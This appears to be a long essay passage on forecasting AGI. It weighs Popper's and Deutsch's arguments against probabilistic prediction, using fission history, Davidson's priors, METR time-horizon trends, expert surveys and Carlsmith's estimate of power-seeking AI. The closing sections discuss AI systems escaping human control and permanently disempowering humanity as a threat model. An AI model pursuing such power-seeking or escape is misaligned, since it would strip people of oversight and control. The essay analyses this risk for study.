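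The story is weaker evidence for this than it appears. Suppose a mathematician works on a problem for 400 days, gives a 1 in 400 chance each morning of solving it that day, and solves it on the last day. His forecasts were perfectly calibrated, because one in 400 came true. On the morning of almost any breakthrough, a sensible researcher will think a breakthrough that day is unlikely.

Wiles could not have predicted the day he would prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but someone might still have given reasonable odds on a proof within ten or twenty years. In 1986 Ken Ribet showed that the theorem would follow from part of another famous conjecture, giving mathematicians a new route to a proof. Most of them thought the conjecture was also out of reach, so it is hard to say how much Ribet's result should have raised the odds.

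The comparison with AGI is also limited because an AI system that falls short of AGI can still do some intellectual work, and researchers can measure how much. A proof with a gap does not prove the theorem, and nobody could measure how far Wiles was from completing his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

### Nuclear energy in 1850, 1933 and 1939

In 1850 nobody knew about atomic nuclei or radioactivity, so nobody could have described a nuclear reactor. A well-informed person could have imagined what nuclear technology would make possible, such as a fuel far more concentrated than coal or a single bomb that could destroy a city, but would have had almost no basis for estimating the odds. One clue came in 1862, when Lord Kelvin calculated that the sun would cool within millions of years unless it had an unknown source of energy.

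Deutsch's choice of 1900 favours his argument. In 1903 Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy calculated that radioactive change releases at least 20,000 times as much energy as chemical change. In 1914 H. G. Wells published *The World Set Free*, a novel in which a scientist learns to release this energy in 1933 and countries later fight a war with "atomic bombs". Wells was lucky with the year, and his bombs did not work like real ones. Still, people had the idea of a nuclear weapon three decades before anyone built one.

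In September 1933 Rutherford, then the world's most famous nuclear physicist, said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good reason to think so, because physicists were bombarding nuclei with charged particles, which the nuclei repelled. Most of the particles missed, and the experiments used far more energy than they released.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London who had read Wells's novel, saw a newspaper report of the speech and looked for a way round the problem. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron the year before, and because neutrons have no charge, nuclei do not repel them. Szilard realized that if an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the number of neutrons could double at each step. After about 80 steps, the reaction would have consumed half a kilogram of uranium.

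Szilard patented the chain reaction in 1934 and spent years looking for an element that would sustain it, not knowing that it was uranium. Like Wiles, he lost hope when the answer was close. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to tell the British Admiralty that it no longer needed to keep his patent secret. A few days earlier in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, a process they called fission.

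Fission could have been discovered earlier. Enrico Fermi bombarded uranium with neutrons in Rome in 1934 and split it without noticing. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but few physicists took her seriously. If they had, they might have known about fission four years before the Second World War began in Europe. Nobody in 1933 could have had good grounds for predicting that the discovery would come in 1938 rather than 1934.

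By early 1939 physicists could ask the much narrower question of whether a splitting uranium nucleus gave off enough neutrons to keep a reaction going. Szilard later recalled that Fermi called such a reaction a "remote possibility". When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said 10 percent, and Rabi replied that this was not remote if they might die of it.

Experiments in New York and Paris found the neutrons within a few months, and Fermi's team produced a controlled chain reaction in 1942. His 10 percent estimate scores poorly, though better than a forecast of zero from someone who had taken "moonshine" literally. A single result is weak evidence of Fermi's skill as a forecaster, but his estimate was meaningful because everyone involved knew what it referred to and which experiments would settle it.

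Physicists were much less sure what a weapon would be like. In 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin estimated that a chain reaction would need about 40 tonnes of uranium, and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft. In 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that less than a kilogram would be enough if it were pure uranium-235, a form that makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium. Niels Bohr thought that nobody could separate enough uranium-235 without turning the whole country into a factory. He was nearly right about the work involved, since the American project later employed more than 100,000 people, but he had not expected a government to pay for it.

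The episode is also a problem for Deutsch's distinction. Rutherford had a good explanation of why the existing methods failed, and Deutsch thinks it is rational to act on the best available explanation. But we cannot tell from an explanation of why known methods fail whether somebody will find one that works.

### The content of a discovery and its occurrence

Popper's second premise combines the claim that nobody can predict the content of a discovery with the claim that nobody can predict that it will occur. The first claim is true, since stating the content would already be making the discovery, but it does not imply the second. A person can have good evidence that a way of doing something exists and that others will find it, without being able to say what it is.

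We can predict some things about knowledge that nobody has yet. For example, nobody knows the next digit of pi after the last one calculated, but we can predict that somebody will find it, estimate when from the speed of computers, and give a 1 in 10 chance that it will be a seven. Mises Wire, a publication of the libertarian Mises Institute, makes a similar argument about television, which people predicted before they knew how to build it.

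Popper's defenders can reply that calculating another digit is routine work and that he meant creative discoveries. That reply works less well for the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev, who in 1871 used gaps in his periodic table to predict three undiscovered elements.

| Mendeleev's name | Discovered as | Predicted atomic weight | Modern value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eka-aluminium | Gallium, 1875 | 68 | 69.7 |
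| Eka-boron | Scandium, 1879 | 44 | 45.0 |
| Eka-silicon | Germanium, 1886 | 72 | 72.6 |

A reader of the Wiles essay raised this example, and the essayist replied that the real discovery was the periodic pattern and that the new elements merely fitted into it. Filling a gap in a theory does differ from inventing one. But if we stop calling something a discovery once somebody predicts it, the claim that discoveries are unpredictable becomes true by definition. We can then conclude nothing about AGI from it until we know whether AGI requires a new theory or only more work within the present ones.

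Mendeleev also made predictions that failed. For example, he predicted that the ether, the substance once thought to carry light, was made of an element lighter than hydrogen. Researchers can count his successes and failures, as they can for any other forecaster.

MacIntyre accepted part of this objection. He thought the rate of discovery could follow statistical patterns. One of the predictable features of social life he listed was that a well-defined problem is more likely to be solved early if more qualified scientists work on it. Forecasters use patterns like these to estimate when an invention will arrive.

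### Betting on fusion power

Most people who say that they have no idea when a discovery will come still prefer some bets to others. *David Deutsch on how to think about the future*, a discussion of a 2011 talk by Deutsch on the website LessWrong, includes a version of this objection. Suppose you must take one of two tickets. One pays £p if a commercial fusion power plant is running by 2030, and the other pays £q if it is not. If x is your degree of belief that the plant will be running, the tickets are worth xp and (1 − x)q to you on average. They are worth the same when:

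x = q / (p + q)

If you would switch from one ticket to the other when p is £19 and q is £1, your degree of belief is 1 in 20, or 5 percent.

A reader offered the essayist a similar pair of bets on fusion, at odds of 100 to 1 on either side. The essayist preferred one but replied that this reflected only a feeling, which contained no information about future discoveries. This is partly right, since a person can hold a degree of belief without good evidence for it.

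But someone's bets on fusion can also reflect evidence. A fusion plant by 2060 is at least as likely as one by 2030, because any plant running by 2030 would also count as having arrived by 2060. A large power plant takes years to build, so a forecaster who sees none under construction has reason to give low odds for next year. Neither judgment requires knowing how engineers will solve the remaining problems. Scoring many forecasts of this kind can test whether such reasons are good enough to support a particular number, which Popper's logic does not settle in advance.

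### The same argument applied to nuclear war

Whether a nuclear war happens depends on what people learn and decide, so Deutsch's rule seems to exclude assigning a probability to war as well as to AGI. The Wiles essay accepts this and calls both kinds of forecast prophecy. A reader pointed out that its author had helped write, two weeks earlier, that the danger of nuclear war was greater than ever. The author replied that they had wanted to remove that phrase.

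MacIntyre's view leads to the same conclusion for a different reason. The invention of new concepts was only one of his four sources of unpredictability, and the other three apply to a nuclear crisis: people cannot foresee their own choices, opponents try to guess each other's plans while hiding their own, and accidents as small as a general's cold can affect a battle. MacIntyre described two researchers who built a computer simulation of the Vietnam War in 1968, partly from an analysis of the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914. The Tet offensive, a surprise attack by communist forces, upset their predictions.

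A count of someone's past breakfasts can predict whether they will drink tea tomorrow better than astrology can. The essayist even denies this, saying that the count gives no meaningful probability. If a man drinks tea on 90 percent of mornings, a forecaster who says 90 percent every day receives an average Brier penalty of 0.09. An astrologer who predicts tea or coffee with complete confidence and is right half the time receives 0.5. Discovering a new coffee could change the man's choice on any morning, but such discoveries are rare.

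This suggests that Popper's first premise is better used as a reason to trust forecasts less as they reach further ahead, whether they concern existing weapons, such as nuclear bombs, or unbuilt machines, such as AGI. New knowledge will probably have little effect on the chance of nuclear war next month, so the record of past crises remains relevant. Over a century, new weapons, defences and political ideas could make that record nearly useless.

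### Precaution without numbers

Deutsch and the essayist both want people to guard against disasters, and think a good explanation of how a disaster could happen is a better reason for precaution than a percentage. The essayist compares us to a turkey whose farmer has fed it every day. If the turkey hears a rumour about Thanksgiving, it should take the rumour seriously and check it rather than calculate odds from its record of good treatment. It could ask, for example, whether any turkeys on the farm are more than a year old.

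The advice is good partly because the test is so informative. The turkey should expect to find no older birds if farmers kill turkeys every November, but their absence would be surprising if farmers don't. The ratio of the probabilities of finding no older birds in these two cases is a likelihood ratio.

Explaining a danger can be enough to justify a precaution that costs little compared with the possible loss. Suppose a precaution costs £1 million and would certainly prevent a loss of £1 billion. On average, it is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 1 in 1,000. Someone who understands the danger may be confident that the chance is higher than that without knowing whether it is 1 percent or 50 percent. So people can sometimes act sensibly without choosing a number, but they still need to judge whether the chance is above the threshold.

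Explanations are less useful when precautions have serious drawbacks or compete with each other. In 1939 Fermi and Szilard understood the chain reaction equally well. Szilard recalled that Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility, while he himself thought it was to assume that the reaction would work and take every precaution. Szilard wanted physicists to keep their neutron results secret, which would have harmed open science. They could not determine from their shared explanation whether the danger was likely enough to justify that harm. Deutsch told Walker that the world is doing too little about artificial pandemics and asteroids, but a government cannot determine from his explanations of the two dangers how to divide its money between them.

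People who refuse to predict may still make predictions without noticing. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom accepts that technological forecasts are notoriously unreliable but rejects the "extreme view" that we can do without them. Arguments about long-term policy often rely on unstated assumptions about the future, and he thinks it is better to state them so that others can criticize them.

Deutsch's main remedy is for civilization to learn faster, especially through fundamental research, because he thinks general knowledge can protect people from dangers that nobody has foreseen. He notes that many past societies could have saved themselves with a little more knowledge, and that none was destroyed by having too much scientific knowledge. But fundamental research also led to the discovery of fission, so his recommendation depends on future discoveries protecting us more than they endanger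 us, and on the protective ones coming in time. Predicting both is hard to distinguish from prophecy by Deutsch's own standard.

He also holds that prophecies are biased towards pessimism, because people who imagine future problems know only today's solutions. Thomas Malthus, who expected population to outgrow the food supply, did not foresee industrial fertilizer. In the LessWrong discussion, a reader objected that anyone who knows the direction of a bias can correct for it, for example by assigning some probability to a solution that nobody has thought of. However, the correction may not always be towards optimism, because unforeseen discoveries can also bring new dangers.

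### Existence is easier to forecast than danger

Popper's argument does not rule out estimating the probability that a described technology will exist by a certain date. A forecaster can base the estimate on indirect evidence, such as how many people are working on the problem, how far they have got, and how long similar inventions took. But nobody can calculate the probability from the content of the discovery itself. Indirect evidence is also weaker for more distant dates, and in 1850 there was almost none for nuclear energy.

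The argument is stronger against estimates of what the technology will do, because its effects depend on how it works. Someone in 1933 could have given odds that physicists would find a way to release nuclear energy. Whether physicists could build a bomb small enough for an aircraft depended on how many neutrons a splitting nucleus gives off and how a rare form of uranium behaves, and in 1933 nobody knew that uranium could split.

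An estimate of when AGI will arrive can have better support than an estimate of whether it will escape human control. Forecasters can use measured progress to estimate the arrival date without knowing which method will succeed, but the risk of escape depends much more on the method. If AGI is a larger version of current systems, researchers can already study much of what matters to that risk, as physicists could with uranium in early 1939. If it needs an idea that nobody has had, they are closer to Szilard in 1933, who could describe a nuclear chain reaction but had not identified an element to test.

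## Probabilities for when AGI will arrive

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) bases an estimate of when AGI will arrive on how long researchers have been trying to build it, which someone can know without understanding how AI works. The field dates from a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, and human-level intelligence was among its aims from the start. Tom Davidson, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined a forecaster who went into isolation in 1956. Each year, the forecaster learns only how much work has gone into AI and that AGI still does not exist.

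### Counting years of research

Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the probability of an event that has not happened yet, works badly for AGI. It would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50 percent chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91 percent chance within ten years. Counting in months instead of years would raise the ten-year figure to 99 percent, even though the research would be the same.

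Davidson lets the forecaster choose f, the probability of success in the first year. With f = 1/100, the forecaster starts as if he had already seen one success in 100 attempts. Each failed year adds another attempt without a success, so after n failed years the probability for the next one is:

P(next year) = 1 / (n + 1/f)

Suppose that nobody built AGI in the 70 years from 1956 to 2025. With f = 1/100, the probability for the next year is 1/170, which leaves a 169/170 chance of failure. If that year fails too, the chance of failure in the following year is 170/171, and so on up to 178/179 in the tenth year. When we multiply these ten fractions, almost everything cancels:

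P(no AGI in ten years) = 169/170 × 170/171 × … × 178/179 = 169/179

So the chance of AGI within ten years is 10/179, or about 5.6 percent. With f = 1/1000, the same steps give 10/1079, or about 0.9 percent.

The result depends mostly on how hard the forecaster thought the problem was in 1956, and less on the 70 years of failure since. Those years cut the first forecaster's yearly probability from 1/100 to 1/170, but the second's only from 1/1000 to 1/1070, because someone who expected the work to take centuries learns little from a few decades without success.

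Davidson looked for a reasonable f in four reference classes. The last column below applies his values to the ten years after 70 failures.

| Reference class | First-year probability | AGI within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build | 1/3000 at the lowest, 1/300 on a cautious estimate, 1/50 on an optimistic one | 0.3%, 2.6% or 7.8% |
| Ambitious technologies under development in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 5.6% |
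| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 4.8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 4.0% |

He thought the technologies in the first row were the most relevant. He listed 11 successes, which had taken a median of 75 years, but he knew such a list leaves out fields that failed. The best data were on mathematical conjectures, though he doubted proving one is much like building AGI. He assumed that two of the developments that transformed society were comparable with AGI, though there may have been none. He settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, described all the arguments as fairly weak, and thought other people could reasonably differ from his figures by a factor of three or more.

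The estimate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Davidson tried counting each 1 percent rise in the total years of work by AI researchers as one attempt, and did the same for each 1 percent rise in the computing power used for the largest AI system. Both quantities were growing quickly, so many attempts would fit into the years before 2036. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4 percent when he counted calendar years, 8 percent when he counted researchers' work and 15 percent when he counted computing power. He combined these with some chance that AGI is impossible, using weights he chose by intuition, and got 8 percent, with a range from 1 to 18 percent.

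The starting date matters less if early years are given less weight. Someone could argue that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC. Counting every year since then equally would add thousands of failures and reduce the chance of AGI by 2036 to 0.2 percent. But a year of the Bronze Age contained far less technical progress than a year of the twentieth century. When Davidson weighted each year by its economic growth, the figure for f = 1/100 rose to 4 percent, compared with 8.9 percent for a start in 1956.

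A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of Davidson's method, objected that AI research had no clear "first trial", so it makes no sense to assign a probability of succeeding at it. Davidson agreed that research is not really a series of identical trials, but argued that using a different mathematical form would change his result by less than a factor of two if the forecaster kept the same beliefs about how hard AGI is.

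A more serious limitation is that the isolated forecaster doesn't know what AI systems can do. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his probabilities for the next few years too high, because the best systems were far from AGI. By 2026 AI systems were doing much of programmers' work, so ignoring this evidence probably makes the method's near-term probabilities too low.

### Everyone has to choose a reference class

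In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the philosopher Alan Hájek (2007) argued that forecasters can't avoid choosing among reference classes by simply stating a degree of belief. Philosophers usually raise the reference class problem against people who define probability as a frequency, but Hájek, who later reviewed Davidson's report, argued that other theories of probability face it too. Someone who gets probabilities from symmetry has to decide which possibilities to treat as equal, and someone who gets them from evidence has to decide which evidence counts. A theory that allows any consistent degree of belief avoids the problem but gives no guidance on which one to hold.

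Hájek suggested treating every probability as conditional. The probability of AGI by 2036 given that it resembles past engineering projects can then differ, without contradiction, from the probability given that it resembles a mathematical conjecture. This removes the question of which probability is "true", but someone planning for AGI still has to decide which one to act on.

More data would help if there were many similar predictions to make. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the reference class problem when people predict many cases at once, though they cannot solve it for any single case. A hospital predicting the recovery of thousands of patients can use such tools, but the arrival of the first AGI is a single case.

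### Extending a trend

A forecaster may be able to measure progress in what AI systems can do and extend the trend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, developed the best-known measure for this. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines an AI system's *50 percent time horizon* as the time a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the researchers estimate how long an expert needs for each task and fit a curve for the AI system's probability of success, which falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

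The original paper found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the analysis with more tasks and found a doubling time of 196 days over the whole record, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. If a horizon H doubles every d days, it reaches a length L after d × log₂(L/H) days. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5, this gives the following dates.

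| Doubling time | One working month (167 hours) | One working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | July 2028 | June 2030 |
| 131 days | September 2027 | December 2028 |
| 89 days | February 2027 | December 2027 |

Choosing a row of the table means deciding whether the future will be more like the past two years or the past seven, which is the reference class problem again. Errors in the horizons matter less. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data in November and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only 1.2 doublings and would shift the dates in the table by four to eight months.

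The tasks may not get harder for AI at a steady rate as they get longer. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how difficult each task was for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4 had a horizon of under 4 minutes in METR's revised figures. Some of the rapid growth after its release in 2023 may therefore have come from AI systems moving through the range where difficulty hardly rose.

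In 2026 the best systems also reached the limit of what METR could measure. Its January set had only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggested that correcting for uncertainty about human times might lower the best systems' horizons by about 30 percent, though anything from 0 to 60 percent remained possible. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, and by May 2026 it estimated the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more.

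METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but AI systems are weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked the systems to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

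The horizon also varies between kinds of work. METR (2026) reported that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. If AGI must do every kind of intellectual work, its arrival depends on the skill that is furthest behind. A skill that is 100 times behind software is 6.6 doublings behind. If it improves at the same rate as software, that is a lag of 1.6 years at the fastest rate in the table and 3.6 years at the slowest.

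### AI 2027 and its revisions

Trends can also speed up if AI systems help build their successors. In April 2025 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario built around this feedback. In it, AI takes over programming early in 2027 and far exceeds human ability by the end of the year. The scenario was earlier than some of the five writers' median forecasts, including Kokotajlo's, which was 2028.

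By the end of 2025, the authors had a new model that put the full automation of programming at around 2030, a few years later than they had previously forecast. In April 2026 they moved their dates earlier again, having estimated that METR's time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. A forecaster who knows which way the next revision will go should make it now, so a forecast that always moves the same way suggests that the forecaster is reacting too slowly. Changes in both directions are not a sign of bad forecasting.

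In November 2026 METR finished an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic, and the findings support the idea of feedback. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (the 95 percent range is 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi considers this several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. He thinks that simply extending the trend would give AI that improves itself without human help in less than a year.

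The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches the opposite conclusion from data on how employees of OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that, on real work, AI systems succeed only at much shorter tasks than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would suggest. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80 percent of the time also grew much more slowly than either predicted. Records of real use are also biased, because employees choose which tasks to give to an AI system.

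Both findings could be correct. People still direct the research at Anthropic and mostly use AI as an assistant, so AI can speed up their work without completing long projects alone. Staff using the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, but overall progress roughly doubled. Unless the staff were exaggerating, speeding up individual tasks evidently does not speed up research overall to the same degree. Outsiders cannot check much of this because the published report left out important findings.

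### Asking researchers and forecasters

Surveys rely on the judgement of people who follow the field instead of a formula. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom (2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed four groups, including the most cited AI researchers, and received 170 replies. They asked when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median dates were 2022 for a 10 percent chance, 2040 for a 50 percent chance and 2075 for a 90 percent chance. The mean date for a 50 percent chance was 2081, four decades after the median, because a minority gave dates centuries away.

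The wording of a question can matter more than the choice of experts. In 2023 the research project AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers and randomly gave them different questions. One group estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and another estimated the same for every *occupation*. The combined forecasts reached 50 percent in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. The date for occupations should not be later, since an occupation consists of tasks. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group was more optimistic than the other. Some people may think of a list of tasks when they hear the first question, but of a hospital without doctors when they hear the second.

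The forecast for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in AI Impacts' survey from the year before. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released between the two surveys. A change that large in one year suggests that many researchers had not held a firm view.

The Forecasting Research Institute published newer results in June 2026. The median date was 2050 among its panel of experts and 2047 among its superforecasters. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80 percent chance. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would give AGI a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 percent chance by 2050, and would reach 50 percent only some years later. Quoting 2050 without the condition makes the panel sound more confident than it is.

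Anyone can make a forecast on the website Metaculus and revise it at any time. According to the careers organization 80,000 Hours, the median date for the first general AI system was about 50 years away in 2020 and had fallen to 2031 by December 2024. In July 2026 the median was October 2032, while a second question with easier tests had a median of August 2028. The main forecast moved about four decades earlier in less than five years, then hardly changed despite large advances in AI.

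| Forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | A machine can do most professions as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | AI outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
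| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes several tests, including a long conversation and assembling a model car | October 2032 |

The dates in this table differ both because people disagree about AI and because the forecasts define AGI differently. The Metaculus date is for a system that passes a fixed set of tests, and it is much earlier than the Institute's date, which is for a system that outperforms strong professionals in every office job. A system could pass the tests long before it could outperform those professionals.

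### How earlier forecasts have turned out

Nobody can check a forecast for 2050 yet, but the dates for some forecasts about narrower AI results have passed. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt asked professional forecasters how well the best AI system would do a year later on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected it to solve about 13 percent of the problems, and it solved 50 percent.

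In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The Brier penalties are 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, close to the maximum of 1. One surprising result could be bad luck, but both groups also underestimated progress on the tournament's other AI benchmarks.

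Newer forecasts have also underestimated the speed of AI progress. The 2026 study *Think Fast* measured AI systems' time horizon, the length of task they could complete, when they did not write out their reasoning. Its median forecast was that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used the same tasks to test the model, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and found that its horizon was probably already 15 to 40 minutes. That estimate is rough because the model completed nearly every task. According to Zvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI research by only 15 to 30 percent in 2026, whereas METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled.

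Forecasts of general intelligence have often been too early. Herbert Simon, who attended the Dartmouth conference, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Other researchers were more cautious. Müller and Bostrom describe a 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists in which the most common estimates of the time until human-level AI were fifty years and more than fifty years.

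Forecasters' underestimates of test results are not enough reason to move every AGI date earlier. A company can train its systems on problems like those in a test, so scores may rise faster than the ability to do ordinary work. Naam's data on real use suggest that this has happened. But these underestimates are good evidence against late AGI dates based on the belief that such tests will remain difficult for AI for decades.

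### Whether AGI still needs a discovery

Much of the disagreement over dates comes from disagreement over whether AGI needs a new scientific idea. Müller and Bostrom asked their respondents which approaches would contribute most, allowing more than one answer. Artificial neural networks, on which today's leading systems depend, were chosen by 39.6 percent, and 32.5 percent chose methods that were "currently completely unknown". Müller and Bostrom found no relevant link between the approaches respondents favoured and the dates they predicted.

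Many experts still doubt that present methods are enough to produce AGI. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76 percent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to do so. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said in September 2026 that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, were "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He argues that a system trained mainly to predict text does not learn enough about how the physical world behaves to plan in it. He often points out that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest language models have from text. He thinks researchers need a different design that learns to predict the consequences of actions.

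People who expect present methods to suffice for AGI rely mainly on the trends. Language models have kept improving as companies trained them with more computing power and better methods, including on tasks that critics had thought beyond them. The Indian Express reports that METR's investigators saw no evidence at Anthropic of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress. OpenAI aims to have an AI system by March 2028 that can carry out AI research. If it succeeds, the need for a new idea might delay AGI only briefly, because AI systems could help find the idea.

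The November results from METR bear directly on this last argument because the models fell short on open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that this did not surprise the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor. Companies can train AI by trial and error on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Training a system to choose a promising research direction is harder, since it may take years to learn whether the choice was good. Present systems are therefore weakest at the kind of work needed to find a new idea, though they could still speed up the search by running more of the experiments that people propose.

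A forecaster can include this disagreement in a probability. Popper's argument rules out knowing what the missing idea would be, but not judging how likely it is that one is missing. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2036 an 80 percent chance if present methods are enough and a 10 percent chance if they are not. These figures are invented for illustration. If s is the probability that present methods are enough, then:

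P(AGI by 2036) = 0.8 × s + 0.1 × (1 − s)

For s = 0.9 this is 73 percent, and for s = 0.1 it is 17 percent. Two people who agree about how fast each path would go can therefore give very different odds if they disagree about s. Researchers will learn more about s as they improve present systems, just as Fermi and Szilard learned in 1939 whether uranium gave off enough neutrons.

### Deciding whether it has happened

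Unlike the physicists of 1939, who agreed on what a chain reaction was, AI researchers do not agree on what would count as AGI. The disagreement became obvious in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The ARC Prize Foundation tested the model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. In March, the best AI system had scored below 1 percent.

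Astra scored 62.7 percent on the foundation's standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test and manages the information it receives. On the same day, it scored 99.9 percent with another harness, which used features OpenAI had designed for managing that information. OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated the test. The foundation considers the lower score the fair one for comparing models, and said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. The business publication Expansión ran the headline "AGI has arrived", but the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that it had.

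Further testing could settle how well Astra solves puzzles, but people would still have to decide whether OpenAI's additional software counts as part of the system, and whether a system that is excellent at puzzles but poor at judging research is general enough to be AGI. People can disagree about even a careful definition. One expert, for example, told Müller and Bostrom that he could not say what a "typical human" was.

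Forecasters get around this difficulty in two ways, each with a drawback. Metaculus lists exact tests, so its users will probably agree on whether a system has passed them, but a system that transforms the economy might fail because it cannot assemble a model car. The Forecasting Research Institute asks whether most of its panel will agree that AGI exists. This is closer to what people care about, but it makes the forecast depend partly on how experts will use the word "AGI".

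An estimate of risk from AGI has to use the same definition of AGI for the arrival date and for the danger. Someone might combine the Metaculus date of 2032 with the probability that an AI system better than people at every job would escape human control. The resulting estimate would be too high if a system could pass the Metaculus tests years before any system became that capable. It could also be too low, because an AI system that fails the tests might still be dangerous if it is very good at computer hacking or AI research.

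## Probabilities of AI catastrophe and the evidence that could settle them

Published odds of AI catastrophe often differ in what counts as a catastrophe and in the period they cover. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* collects several that people were quoting in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10 percent. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had given a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI causes human extinction, though Axios gives no time frame for his estimate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. According to Axios, 10 percent can be shorthand inside an AI company for enormous uncertainty. If so, we can infer little more from some of these numbers than that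 the speaker is worried and unsure.

### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best people at tasks such as science, hacking or political strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from having power over people. He broke his estimate into steps, and each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

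| Step | Probability | A reason it might not happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at a reasonable cost | 65% | Progress in AI may be too slow |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | More specialized systems may do the same work |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | Training and testing may remove most of the tendency |
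| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller accidents may lead people to take precautions |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | People may regain control |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | The AI systems may create a good future |

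Multiplying the six probabilities gives 5.1 percent. Carlsmith said he might add a percentage point or two for routes to disaster that don't fit the steps. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10 percent.
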